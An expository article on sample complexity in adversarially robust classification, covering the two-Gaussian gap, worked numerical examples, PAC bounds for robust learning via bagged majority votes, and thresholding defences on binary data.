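# Data distributions on which adversarially robust learning needs few extra samples

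## Robust error and the extra samples it can require

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input, such as an image, to one of several classes. Classifiers learned from data can be very accurate and still fail when someone makes small, deliberate changes to their input. For example, a network that labels a photograph correctly may give a wrong label with high confidence after someone alters the pixels by amounts that a person may not even notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples and have found them in image classification, speech recognition and malware detection. A classifier is adversarially robust if no change below a stated size can make it give a wrong answer. Depending on the distribution that the data come from, learning such a classifier can take many more training examples than learning one that is merely accurate.

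### Two kinds of error

An example is a pair (x, y) drawn at random from some distribution, where x is a list of d numbers and y is the correct label. The number d is the ambient dimension. The *standard error* of a classifier f is the probability that it mislabels a new, unaltered example (f(x) ≠ y).

For the robust version, an adversary may replace x with any member of a *perturbation set* B(x) before it reaches the classifier. This set contains the inputs that count as small changes of x, including x itself. The *robust error* is the probability that B(x) contains at least one x′ with f(x′) ≠ y, and robust accuracy is one minus that probability. Robust error is never below standard error, because the adversary can always leave x unchanged. A classifier that gives every input the same label is a useful baseline. With two equally common classes, its robust error is exactly 1/2, because no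 perturbation can change its output.

Usually B(x) contains every input within a distance ε of x, the *perturbation radius*, and the choice of norm determines how distance is measured. The sup-norm (ℓ∞) measures a change by its largest effect on any single coordinate. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The two norms allow very different changes to images. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. Each value is scaled to run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. The customary sup-norm radius of 8/255 lets the adversary shift all 3,072 values at once, each by up to eight steps. The customary Euclidean radius of 0.5 limits the combined change, so the adversary can move one value by half its range or all of them by about 2.3 steps each.

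In Bunzel's (2026) survey *VanillaBench*, the most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly and 75.28% under sup-norm attack at radius 8/255. Its standard error is therefore 6.4% and its measured robust error about 25%. The true robust error may be higher, because an attack can fail to find a harmful perturbation that exists. The best ordinary classifiers label 99.5% of unaltered images correctly.

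*Sample complexity* is the number of training examples needed to reach a given error. The *sample-complexity gap* is the number needed for low robust error divided by the number needed for low standard error on the same data.

The usual method for lowering robust error is adversarial training, which trains the model on copies of the examples, each altered by the allowed perturbation on which the model currently does worst. Finding the exact worst case is infeasible for a large network, so practitioners search for a harmful one with several gradient steps before each update, which makes training take much more computation. The idealized form of adversarial training is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which picks the classifier from a fixed class with the fewest robust errors on the training set. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026)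 uses RERM as its building block.

A network can make few robust errors on its training set and still make many on new data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the whole training set even under attack. On test images it reached 47% robust accuracy, then the best published figure, although it classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly. The same procedure on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, gave around 90% robust accuracy, with only a small difference between training and test. The CIFAR-10 network could therefore fit its training images robustly but failed to generalize, possibly because the training set was too small.

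### The two-Gaussian benchmark

To find out whether extra data are ever unavoidable, Schmidt and colleagues studied a distribution simple enough to analyse completely. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is x = yθ + σz, where θ is a fixed vector that the learner does not know, z holds d independent standard Gaussian values, and σ sets the noise level. The two classes are therefore round clouds centred at θ and −θ. The vector θ has length √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size, and σ is a small constant times d^(1/4). In high dimension, the noise in each coordinate is much larger than the signal, so a single coordinate predicts the label only weakly, but a classifier can combine all d of them.

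One example is enough for accuracy. The learner sets w = yx and labels new inputs by the sign of the inner product w·x. This w is θ plus noise, and the noise is much longer than θ. Still, w has an inner product of about d with θ and a length of about σ√d. After w is rescaled to length 1, its inner product with a new input therefore has a signal of about √d/σ and noise of size σ. Their ratio is √d/σ², which stays constant as d grows precisely when σ is of order d^(1/4). If the constant factor in σ is small enough, the standard error is at most 1%, with high probability over the draw of that one example.

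A sup-norm adversary does the most harm to a linear classifier by pushing every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score for the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length 1 and its weight is spread over all coordinates, this reduction is of order ε√d. The signal is √d times the cosine of the angle between w and θ, so the classifier stays accurate only if that cosine exceeds some constant multiple of ε. One example gives a cosine of only about 1/σ. The average of n examples, each multiplied by its label, gives about 1/√(1 + σ²/n), which is large enough once n is of order ε²σ², or equivalently ε²√d.

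The theorems of Schmidt and colleagues confirm this. For ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, averaging a constant times ε²√d examples gives a classifier with robust error at most 1%, with high probability. For smaller ε, a single example is still enough. No learning algorithm can need many fewer examples in general, because with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d of them, any algorithm's expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, almost that of a classifier that ignores its input. For constant ε, the gap between the number of examples needed for standard and for robust learning therefore grows like √d, up to a logarithmic factor.

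The proof of the lower bound draws θ at random, with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, so its length is about √d. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is a shrunken average, m. Given only those examples, a new positive input follows a Gaussian distribution centred at m, and a new negative input follows a Gaussian with the same covariance centred at −m. The adversary subtracts m from the positive inputs and adds it to the negative ones. Both distributions are then centred at the origin, so the classes are indistinguishable and every classifier is wrong half the time on average, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. The adversary can make this change as long as no coordinate of m exceeds ε in size. Typical coordinates of m have size √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of the d coordinates is bigger by a factor of order √(log d), which produces the logarithm in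 the bound.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, found a similar gap for simplified transformers that infer a Gaussian classification task from labelled demonstrations in their prompt. Under mild conditions, robust prediction against Euclidean perturbations takes more demonstrations than standard prediction, even when each only has to come equally close to its own lowest attainable error.

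### A worked example

Take d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, and let every coordinate of θ be +1 or −1. These values lie outside the range of the upper-bound theorem, whose proof asks for σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32 (about 0.31 here) and ε ≤ 1/4, so the errors need a direct calculation. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, state an exact formula for any linear classifier on Gaussian data. In the present case it reads

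robust error = Φ̄( (w·θ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w and Φ̄(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value exceeds t. Setting ε = 0 gives the standard error.

After averaging n examples, each weight is ±1 plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 5/√n. Since d is large, w·θ is close to 10,000 and ‖w‖₂ is close to 100·√(1 + 25/n). The norm ‖w‖₁ is close to 10,000 times the mean absolute value of a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 5/√n. This mean absolute value is 4.07, 1.96, 1.51 and 1.17 for n = 1, 5, 10 and 25. Dividing every quantity in the table by ‖w‖₂ makes the noise 5 in every row.

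| Examples | Signal | Adversary removes | Margin left | Margin ÷ noise | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.6 | 39.9 | −20.3 | −4.1 | 0.004% | above 99.99% |
| 5 | 40.8 | 40.0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | about 43% |
| 10 | 53.5 | 40.2 | 13.2 | 2.6 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | about 0.4% |
| 25 | 70.7 | 41.2 | 29.5 | 5.9 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | about 2 in a billion |

With one example, the classifier mislabels about 4 in 100,000 unaltered inputs, but the adversary can make it mislabel nearly all inputs. The amount that the adversary removes from the signal hardly changes from row to row, while extra examples increase the signal by aligning the classifier better with θ. At five examples, the signal and the amount removed almost cancel, so ordinary variation in which examples are drawn moves the robust error between roughly 37% and 50%. Nine examples bring it to about 1.2%, and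 ten is the smallest number that brings it under 1%.

The averaged classifier needs ten examples here, but this does not show that every method does. With its explicit constants, the general lower bound is less than one example at these values, and it becomes informative only at much larger d. As Dan and colleagues point out, the averaged classifier approaches the rule with the lowest standard error as the amount of data grows. In this example, that rule also has the lowest robust error, because all coordinates of θ are equal in size. When they are unequal, the two rules can differ, and the averaged classifier's robust error then levels off above the best attainable value.

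### Existence, samples and computation

Robust error can be high because there is too little data, because no robust classifier exists, or because one exists but can't be computed in reasonable time. Discussions of adversarial examples often fail to distinguish these causes.

An example from Dan and colleagues shows that a classifier with low robust error may not exist. The example has σ = 1 and a sup-norm adversary of radius 6/√d. In one problem, θ has a single non-zero coordinate, equal to 6; in another, every coordinate of θ equals 6/√d. Both vectors have length 6, so the problems are equally easy without an adversary. But in the spread-out problem, the adversary can cancel θ completely, so no classifier gets below a robust error of 1/2, even with unlimited data. In the concentrated problem, the best robust error is below one in a hundred million once d is large. A sample-complexity gap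 is meaningful only in problems like the concentrated one, where a classifier with low robust error exists.

Robust learning can be computationally infeasible even when data are plentiful. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, describe a construction by Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn in which the inputs are strings of bits. The first bit reveals the class, so standard learning is trivial. The remaining bits are truly random in one class and the output of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator in the other. If an adversary overwrites the first bit, the classifier must tell pseudorandom strings from random ones, which no efficient algorithm can do without the generator's secret key if the cryptography is sound. A robust classifier still exists, because the generator's outputs are a tiny fraction of all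 possible strings.

Robust learning is easier on some other distributions. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) considered standard Gaussian inputs and Euclidean perturbations, and used the classifiers whose decision boundary passes close to few inputs as their benchmark. When the perturbation radius is small relative to the accuracy sought, their algorithm learns a robust classifier in nearly the same running time that the best comparable method needs for accuracy alone.

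From here on, the question is how many examples a learner needs, which is separate from both. In the two-Gaussian model, a robust classifier exists and is easy to compute because it is a weighted sum; the learner lacks only the data to find the weights. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, showed that the number of examples needed is limited in many problems. Suppose the unknown distribution is one of a finite list, and each distribution on the list has a robust classifier. A learner with unlimited time can test all these classifiers on the training set and keep the one with the fewest robust errors. The number of examples this takes grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list. For a list of 2^d distributions, which is essentially what the Gaussian lower bound uses, that means on the order of d examples.

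The ceiling allows the √d gap, but real data need not look like two Gaussian clouds at that noise level. Schmidt and colleagues noted that the noise in real images could be much smaller, and that a learner with prior knowledge of θ could need fewer samples than their lower bound, which holds only on average over all possible directions of θ. In the same paper, they gave a model with binary features in which the gap disappears. Hanneke and Shaeiri have since proved that robust learning needs no more examples than standard learning, up to a constant factor, when each is measured by its worst case over all distributions.

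## Why there is no gap in the worst case over distributions

The two-Gaussian gap applies to one family of distributions. Learning theorists more often look for guarantees that hold for every distribution. They proved only in 2026 that robustness increases the worst-case number of samples needed by at most a constant factor.

### Guarantees for every distribution

A distribution-free guarantee compares the learner with a class H of classifiers, such as all linear ones. The learner receives n examples from an unknown distribution. In the *realizable* setting, some classifier in H has robust error zero on that distribution, and the learner must reach robust error at most η. The *agnostic* setting drops this assumption, and the learner must come within η of the lowest robust error in H. In both settings the learner may fail with probability at most δ, because the examples drawn can be unrepresentative.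 This framework is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The sample complexity of H is the smallest n with which one learner succeeds on every distribution the setting allows. If each perturbation set B(x) contains only x, robust learning becomes standard learning.

The sample complexity of standard learning depends on H only through its VC dimension v. A class *shatters* a set of points if its members can label them in every possible way, and v is the size of the largest set that it shatters. For example, the classifiers that cut a line at some point and label everything to the right positive have v = 1, because they can give a single point either label but can't label the left one of two points positive and the right one negative. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have v = d + 1. Standard learning takes on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/η examples in the realizable setting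 and (v + log(1/δ))/η² in the agnostic one, and no learner can beat these rates by more than a constant factor.

Choosing the member of H with the fewest training errors comes close to these rates. That learner is *proper*, meaning that its output always belongs to H. An *improper* learner may output any classifier, such as a majority vote of several members of H, which need not itself belong to H. Restricting learners to be proper requires few extra samples in standard learning but can make robust learning impossible.

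### From linear classifiers to a class with no proper learner

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, treated the adversary as a change to the class, replacing each classifier h with a corrupted version. If h gives all of B(x) the same label, the corrupted version gives x that label. Otherwise it outputs a third value that always counts as wrong. The VC dimension of the corrupted class, which they call the adversarial VC dimension, gives an upper bound on the number of examples that RERM needs.

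For linear classifiers in d dimensions, the adversarial VC dimension is d + 1, the same as without an adversary. This holds for every fixed radius in the sup-norm, the Euclidean norm and the other usual norms. A linear classifier computes a score a·x − b and predicts its sign. The adversary can lower the score for the correct label by up to an amount that depends on a but not on x. Multiplying a and b by the same positive number changes no prediction, so one can rescale them to make this amount 1. The classifier is then robustly correct on an example when its score for the correct label exceeds 1. On any list of points, the scores are linear functions of the d + 1 numbers in a and b. Comparing them with 1 instead of 0 does not make every pattern of errors possible on d + 2 points. This result settled a question that Schmidt and colleagues had raised.

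For other classes, the adversarial VC dimension can exceed v. In one example from Cullina and colleagues, each classifier labels a single point of the d-dimensional integer grid positive and all other points negative. No classifier labels two points positive, so v = 1. If the adversary can move every coordinate by up to 1, each classifier makes robust errors on negative examples throughout a cube around its positive point. These cubes overlap in enough ways to produce all 2^d patterns of errors on a suitable set of d negative examples, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least d. Cullina and colleagues' upper bound therefore grows with d, but a growing upper bound does not by itself show that a learner needs more data.

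*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) showed that for some classes a proper learner fails however much data it has. For a given m, the construction uses 3m points, all with the correct label +1, spaced so widely that their perturbation sets do not overlap. Every classifier in the class labels all 3m points correctly, but for m of them it gives the label −1 to one input in the point's perturbation set. The class has one classifier for every choice of m points, and no two classifiers give −1 to the same input, which keeps the VC dimension at 1 or below.

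The data come uniformly from 2m of the 3m points. The classifier whose flaws all lie around the other m points has robust error zero, so the problem is realizable. After m examples, a learner has seen at most m of the 2m points. Any classifier it picks from the class has m flaws, and the learner can't tell which of the unseen points are outside the 2m, where flaws would add no error. For some choice of the 2m points, its expected robust error is at least 1/4. Montasser and colleagues joined such constructions for all m into a single class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. RERM is proper, so it fails on this class.

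Yet the task is easy for an improper learner, which can label every input +1 and make no errors. The majority vote of any three different members of the class built for a given m also makes no errors, because no two members are wrong at the same input.

The same paper gives an improper learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. It uses boosting, which trains a sequence of classifiers, each with more weight on the inputs that earlier ones got wrong, and then takes a vote. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of v·v*/η examples in the realizable setting. Here v* is the *dual VC dimension*, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers and is the size of the largest set of classifiers in H for which every combination of labels occurs at some input. Since v* can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, the bound can be exponential in v. Montasser and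 colleagues left open whether a bound linear in v was possible.

The number of examples needed can also be much smaller than v. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, give the example of an adversary who can turn any input into any other. Even if H contains every classifier, and so has infinite VC dimension, only the two constant classifiers are worth considering, and one example is enough to choose between them. They constructed a learner that is close to optimal for each combination of class and perturbation sets, and conjectured that it never needs more than on the order of v examples.

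### Voting over resampled data

In August 2026, Montasser proved the linear bound in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. The method is bagging, a technique from the 1990s that trains classifiers on many random resamples of the data and takes their majority vote. Montasser's version runs RERM on each resample, which is drawn with replacement from an initial stretch of the training set. In the realizable setting, the robust error of the vote is at most a constant times (v + log(1/δ))/n for all perturbation sets, however large.

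A vote can succeed where a single RERM fails. A single RERM may misclassify at least one perturbation of nearly every new example, and one is enough for the adversary. A vote is harder to attack because the same perturbation must fool at least half of the classifiers.

To see why such perturbations are rare, suppose we fix one perturbation of every possible input before drawing the training set. RERM classifies every perturbation of its training examples correctly, so on the fixed perturbations it is a standard learner with no training errors. Its chance of misclassifying a new one is therefore of order v/n, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound still holds if we fix, for each input, the perturbation that the largest share of possible RERMs would misclassify, because that choice does not depend on the particular training set. Few inputs can therefore have a perturbation that half of the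 RERMs misclassify.

In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independent proof of the realizable rate, along with the matching result for the agnostic setting, where Montasser's bound has extra logarithmic factors. If the best classifier in H has robust error R, their learner exceeds R by at most a constant times

√(R(v + log(1/δ))/n) + (v + log(1/δ))/n.

This gives the same rates as standard learning in both settings. No better rates can hold for every perturbation set, because standard learning is the special case in which B(x) contains only x.

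### The counting proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the realizable case needs only elementary counting. Their learner runs RERM on each of the 2^n subsets of the training set and takes a majority vote. This amounts to keeping each example with probability 1/2, so they call the method binomial bagging.

To measure the vote's error, we leave out each of the n examples in turn, train the vote on the other n − 1, and test it on the missing example under attack. Let q be the number of robust errors. The claim is that q ≤ 60v for every n and every training set on which some member of H makes no robust errors. This clearly holds if q ≤ v, so suppose that q > v.

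1. For each of the q examples, choose a perturbation z_i in B(x_i) at which the vote trained without example i is wrong.
2. Half of all subsets omit example i, and at least half of the classifiers trained on those subsets are wrong at z_i. So at least a quarter of all subsets give a classifier that is wrong at z_i. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier is wrong at q/4 or more of the q chosen inputs.
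3. At least 1/16 of the subsets must then give a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more of these inputs. If the share were smaller, the average would be below (1/16)·q + (15/16)·(q/5), which is exactly q/4.
4. Each classifier has a pattern of right and wrong answers on the q inputs. By a standard result, the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension v can produce at most (eq/v)^v such patterns, where e is about 2.718. So one particular pattern, with at least q/5 wrong answers, must come from at least 2^n/(16(eq/v)^v) subsets.
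5. If a subset contains example i, RERM classifies all of B(x_i) correctly, including z_i. A subset that gives this pattern must therefore omit every example for which the pattern has a wrong answer. That is at least q/5 examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets omit them all.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together require 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/v)^v. The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only like a power of q. For v = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side about 2,610, so the inequality already fails. It also fails for larger v and whenever q/v exceeds 60.

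The n training examples and a new test example are n + 1 draws from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the test example. The expected robust error of the vote is therefore at most 60v/(n + 1). With v = 1, about 6,000 examples are enough to bring it down to 1%. This bound also holds for the 2019 class on which RERM alone fails with any number of examples.

The argument does not depend on the size or shape of the perturbation sets, because it uses only the fact, in step 5, that RERM is correct on the whole perturbation set of each example it has seen. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability rather than only on average, Hanneke and Shaeiri combine votes trained on initial stretches of different lengths. Step 5 fails in the agnostic setting because RERM can be wrong even on its own training examples. For that setting, they bound the difference between errors on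 kept and omitted examples, and use held-out data to choose what share of the votes a positive label requires.

### How the Gaussian gap fits in

These theorems are consistent with the gap in the two-Gaussian model. The worst-case comparison is between standard learning on its hardest distribution and robust learning on its own hardest distribution, whereas a sample-complexity gap compares the two on the same distribution. The table shows both comparisons for linear classifiers, with a fixed target error and a constant sup-norm radius.

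| Distribution | Examples for standard learning | Examples for robust learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest for each task | order d | order d | constant |
| Two-Gaussian model | 1 | order √d, up to a logarithm | order √d, up to a logarithm |

Robust learning needs fewer samples in the Gaussian model than in the worst case, about √d rather than d. When d = 10,000, √d is only 100. Standard learning needs even fewer samples in the Gaussian model, because a much rougher estimate of the direction between the classes is enough.

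A gap therefore arises when a particular distribution reduces the number of examples needed for standard learning but doesn't reduce the number for robust learning as much. If a class of VC dimension v contains a classifier with low enough robust error, robust learning to a fixed target error needs at most on the order of v examples, so the ratio of robust to standard sample sizes is also at most of order v. For linear classifiers, this limit is of order d. A gap exponential in d can occur only if every class that contains the required robust classifiers has a VC dimension exponential in d.

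For any other distribution, one has to find out what lets standard learning succeed with few samples and whether robust learning benefits from it equally. If it does, there is no gap. There is also no gap if nothing about the distribution reduces the number of samples standard learning needs, because both tasks then need many.

### Limits of the worst-case result

The learner in both 2026 papers is improper, and for some classes it must be. For others, Hanneke and Shaeiri can replace the vote with a member of H. This works if there is a number p such that, for every vote, some member of H agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/p of the voters dissent. The number of examples then grows like p·v·log p instead of v.

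Proper learning is also possible when the perturbation sets are finite. If each has at most K members, RERM alone needs on the order of v·log K/η examples, up to further logarithms, according to a result of Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour cited by Montasser. Montasser and colleagues found that proper learners sometimes can't avoid a factor of log K. For a CIFAR-10 image with sup-norm radius 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, so K can be as large as 17^3,072, which has a natural logarithm of about 8,700. RERM's guarantee is then thousands of times weaker than the vote's.

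RERM also requires knowledge of the perturbation sets. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) considers learners that only have access to a perfect attack, a procedure that either finds a harmful perturbation of a given example or confirms that none exists. Montasser's result reduces the number of attacks needed in that setting from exponential to polynomial in v and v*, multiplied by a further complexity measure of the class. Even with known sets, adversarial training and the 2026 votes use only the perturbations of the training examples. In 2022, Montasser and colleagues gave a class of infinite VC dimension on which every learner of this kind can fail, although a learner that uses the perturbation sets of all inputs needs no examples.

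The method can also require a lot of computation. Running RERM on all 2^n subsets is infeasible, so Montasser uses a random selection, which takes on the order of v* + log(1/δ) runs. This is manageable for linear classifiers, where v* is of the same order as v, but not for some other classes. Montasser proved that the dependence on v* is unavoidable for learners that can access the class only through RERM. For every v there are classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which any such learner with fewer than v* runs has a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. With v = 10, that means at least 2,047 runs. The bound holds because, for any set of fewer than v* classifiers, there are two inputs with opposite correct labels that each classifier in the set labels the same way. The learner then has almost no information about which input is positive. In standard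 learning, a vote of three classifiers is enough for the optimal rate.

Bounds based on VC dimension are uninformative for large neural networks. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the bound 60v/(n + 1) exceeds 1 once the VC dimension v is above 833, and a network that can fit every possible labelling of those images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000. Yet ordinary networks reach low standard error on this dataset, so standard learning on images must need far fewer samples than in the worst case. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues is much less accurate under attack than on unaltered test images, as one would expect if the image distribution reduced the samples needed for robust learning by less than it does for standard learning. But adversarial training only approximates RERM, and Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting over adversarially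 trained networks would reduce their robust error.

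## Binary features, where one example and a threshold suffice

Schmidt and colleagues compared the two-Gaussian model with one whose coordinates predict the label just as weakly but take only two values. They had MNIST in mind, where most pixels are almost fully black or white. In this model, one example is enough for both standard and robust learning if the classifier rounds its input first.

### The Bernoulli model

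The positive class is assigned a corner θ of the cube {−1, +1}^d, which the learner does not know, and the negative class is assigned the opposite corner, −θ. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given y, each coordinate x_i independently equals yθ_i with probability 1/2 + τ and −yθ_i otherwise. The bias τ sets the strength of the signal, from 0, where the input carries no information about the label, to 1/2, where every input is exactly the corner of its class.

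For standard learning, one example gives an error of at most 1%, with high probability, if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). As in the Gaussian model, the learner sets w = yx and labels new inputs by the sign of w·x. Both w and a new positive input match θ on slightly more than half of the coordinates, so they match each other slightly more often than not. The average of w·x is 4τ²d for a positive input and −4τ²d for a negative one, with noise of about √d. The ratio of the average's size to the noise, 4τ²√d, stays constant as d grows when τ is of order d^(−1/4).

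A learner that must output a linear classifier needs many examples to be robust. Schmidt and colleagues drew θ at random from all corners, set τ to a constant times d^(−1/4) and took a sup-norm radius ε below 3τ. Any such learner then needs on the order of ε²d/log d examples, because with many fewer its expected robust error stays close to 1/2. When ε is of order τ, this comes to √d/log d, about the same as in the Gaussian model.

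1. Each example gives one noisy vote on each sign θ_i, which is right with probability 1/2 + τ. After n examples, with n below 1/τ², the expected value of θ_i given the data is at most of order τ√(n log d) in size. With high probability, this holds for all d coordinates at once.
2. For any weights w computed from the data, w·θ is therefore on average at most of order τ√(n log d)·‖w‖₁. The mean score on a new example is 2τ times w·θ, so it is at most of order τ²√(n log d)·‖w‖₁.
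3. The adversary lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁. Both amounts are proportional to ‖w‖₁, so no choice of weights helps. The mean score can survive the attack only if n is at least of order ε²/(τ⁴ log d), which is ε²d/log d at this τ.

Because a low mean score does not by itself imply a high error, Schmidt and colleagues complete the proof by splitting each coordinate's contribution into two parts. One is non-negative with a small mean, and the other is symmetric, so its sum across coordinates is zero or less at least half the time.

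At larger radii, more data do not help a linear classifier. Even with w = θ, the mean score is 2τ‖w‖₁, so the adversary cancels it at ε = 2τ. Beyond ε = 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, far above 1%. Some still do better than guessing. For example, a classifier that copies a single coordinate, with the right sign, is wrong with probability 1/2 − τ at every radius below 1.

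### Why thresholding undoes the perturbation

Thresholding removes both limits. Let T replace each coordinate with +1 if it is at least 0 and with −1 otherwise, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·T(x), where w = yx is computed from one example as before. With high probability, its robust error is at most 1% for every ε below 1.

To prove this, take any input x from the model and any perturbation x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε < 1. If x_i = +1, then x′_i ≥ 1 − ε > 0, so T returns +1. If x_i = −1, then x′_i ≤ −1 + ε < 0, so T returns −1. Therefore T(x′) = x. The classifier thus gives x′ the same label as x, so its robust error equals its standard error.

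The sample-complexity gap is therefore 1 in this model. The lower bound for linear learners does not apply because the sign of w·T(x) is not a linear function of x. Thresholding needs no training data, since the cut-off is fixed in advance. No classifier can tolerate a larger radius, because at ε = 1 the adversary can move every input of either class to the all-zeros point, and any label for that point is wrong for one of the two classes.

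### A worked example

With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each coordinate matches the corner of its class with probability 0.6. The theorem's explicit constant requires τ to be at least about 0.123 at this d, so we must again calculate the errors directly.

Let w come from one example. A new example, multiplied by its label, matches w on about 5,200 coordinates and differs on about 4,800. The score therefore has mean 400 and standard deviation about 100, which gives a standard error of about 3 in 100,000. The sup-norm adversary lowers the score by ε for each of the 10,000 coordinates. A shift of 0.04 is small compared with the distance of 2 between the possible values, but 10,000 such shifts add up to 400 and cancel the mean score. The robust error is about 2% at ε = 0.02 and about one half at 0.04, and at 0.08 nearly every input is misclassified.

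When w = θ, the mean score is 2,000, the spread is nearly the same, and the adversary needs ε = 0.2 to cancel that mean. The table lists the radius at which each classifier's robust error reaches about one half. The last column halves each radius to convert it to the scale on which pixel values run from 0 to 1, since that scale is half as long.

| Classifier | Mean score | ‖w‖₁ | Breaks near ε = | On the 0-to-1 scale |
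|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one example | 400 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Linear, average of ten examples | 400 | 2,940 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Best linear (w = θ) | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Thresholding, then one example | 400 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The one-example linear classifier fails at perturbations of about 5/255, the best linear classifier at about 25/255, and the thresholded classifier at about 127/255. The thresholded classifier's error stays at 3 in 100,000 until perturbations reach its limit.

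These numbers are close to those of the earlier Gaussian example, which had σ = 5 and ε = 0.5. Dividing that example's inputs by 5 gives coordinates with a mean of ±0.2, noise with standard deviation 1 and a perturbation radius of 0.1. The binary coordinates have the same mean and noise with standard deviation 0.98. At ε = 0.1, the average of nine examples has a robust error of about 1.3% and the average of ten about 0.2%, so ten is again the smallest number that brings the error under 1%. The results are similar because a linear classifier that combines many coordinates depends almost entirely on their means and variances, which are nearly the same in the two models. Thresholding works differently in the two models because it depends on where the individual values lie.

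### The empty band around the cut-off

The proof uses only the fact that no coordinate has a value within ε of the cut-off, so a perturbation of at most ε can't move a coordinate across it. In the Bernoulli model, no values lie between −1 and +1. The proof would also work if each coordinate had its own cut-off and the values more than ε away from it varied freely.

Under this condition, thresholding makes robust error equal to standard error for any classifier applied afterwards, including a neural network. Robust learning then needs no more examples than standard learning from the thresholded data. If the data are already binary, thresholding loses no information, so robust learning against a sup-norm adversary with ε below 1 needs no extra examples, however complicated the labeling rule.

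For other data, the thresholded input must still determine the label. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a single pixel whose value is near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. No values lie close to 0.5, but a cut-off there maps both classes to the same value. A cut-off at 0.8 would separate the classes and withstand perturbations of just under 0.2.

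The same idea works with more than two levels. If the data lie on an evenly spaced grid, rounding to the nearest grid point removes any sup-norm perturbation smaller than half a step. *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) points out that this protection comes from the rounding, not from anything the classifier has learned. In its experiments on binary inputs, models that rounded first had exactly the same accuracy with and without a simple gradient attack, up to a radius of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. But a fine grid gives almost no protection. Ordinary images already lie on a grid of 256 levels, where half a step is 1/510, and the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is 16 times as large.

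Chen and colleagues also considered a model in which each pixel is one of several unknown levels plus noise. The levels are at least Γ apart, and the noise is at most Γ/8. The learner estimates the levels from the most common pixel values in the training set, to within an error ν smaller than Γ/16. If the adversary's radius is at most 5ν, the noise, estimation error and perturbation add up to less than Γ/2, so every pixel still maps to the right level. The estimate can need few images because each image contributes all its pixels. The classifier applied afterwards only has to tolerate the small errors in the estimated levels.

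### Nearly binary data

In real data, some values will fall inside the band. Suppose the thresholded inputs still follow the Bernoulli model, but up to m of each input's original coordinates lie within ε of the cut-off. The adversary can flip only those coordinates, and with weights of ±1 each flip lowers the score by 2. The robust error is therefore at most the probability that the score on an unaltered input is 2m or less.

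In the worked example, the one-example classifier has robust error below 1% when m is at most about 80, or 0.8% of the coordinates. At m = 200, the bound reaches one half. With w = θ, about 880 coordinates can lie in the band before the bound exceeds 1%. These figures apply when every coordinate in the band supports the correct label before the attack. If the band contains a random selection of coordinates, nearly half of them already count against the correct label. The adversary gains nothing by flipping those, so the loss is close to m instead of 2m.

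The one-example classifier's mean score exceeds a loss of 2m as long as the share of coordinates in the band is below 2τ². For the best weights, the limit is τ. When τ is of order d^(−1/4), the one-example limit is only of order 1/√d, so "nearly binary" is a strict requirement in high dimension. If a fixed percentage of coordinates can cross the cut-off, one example may no longer be enough, and more examples help again by bringing w closer to θ.

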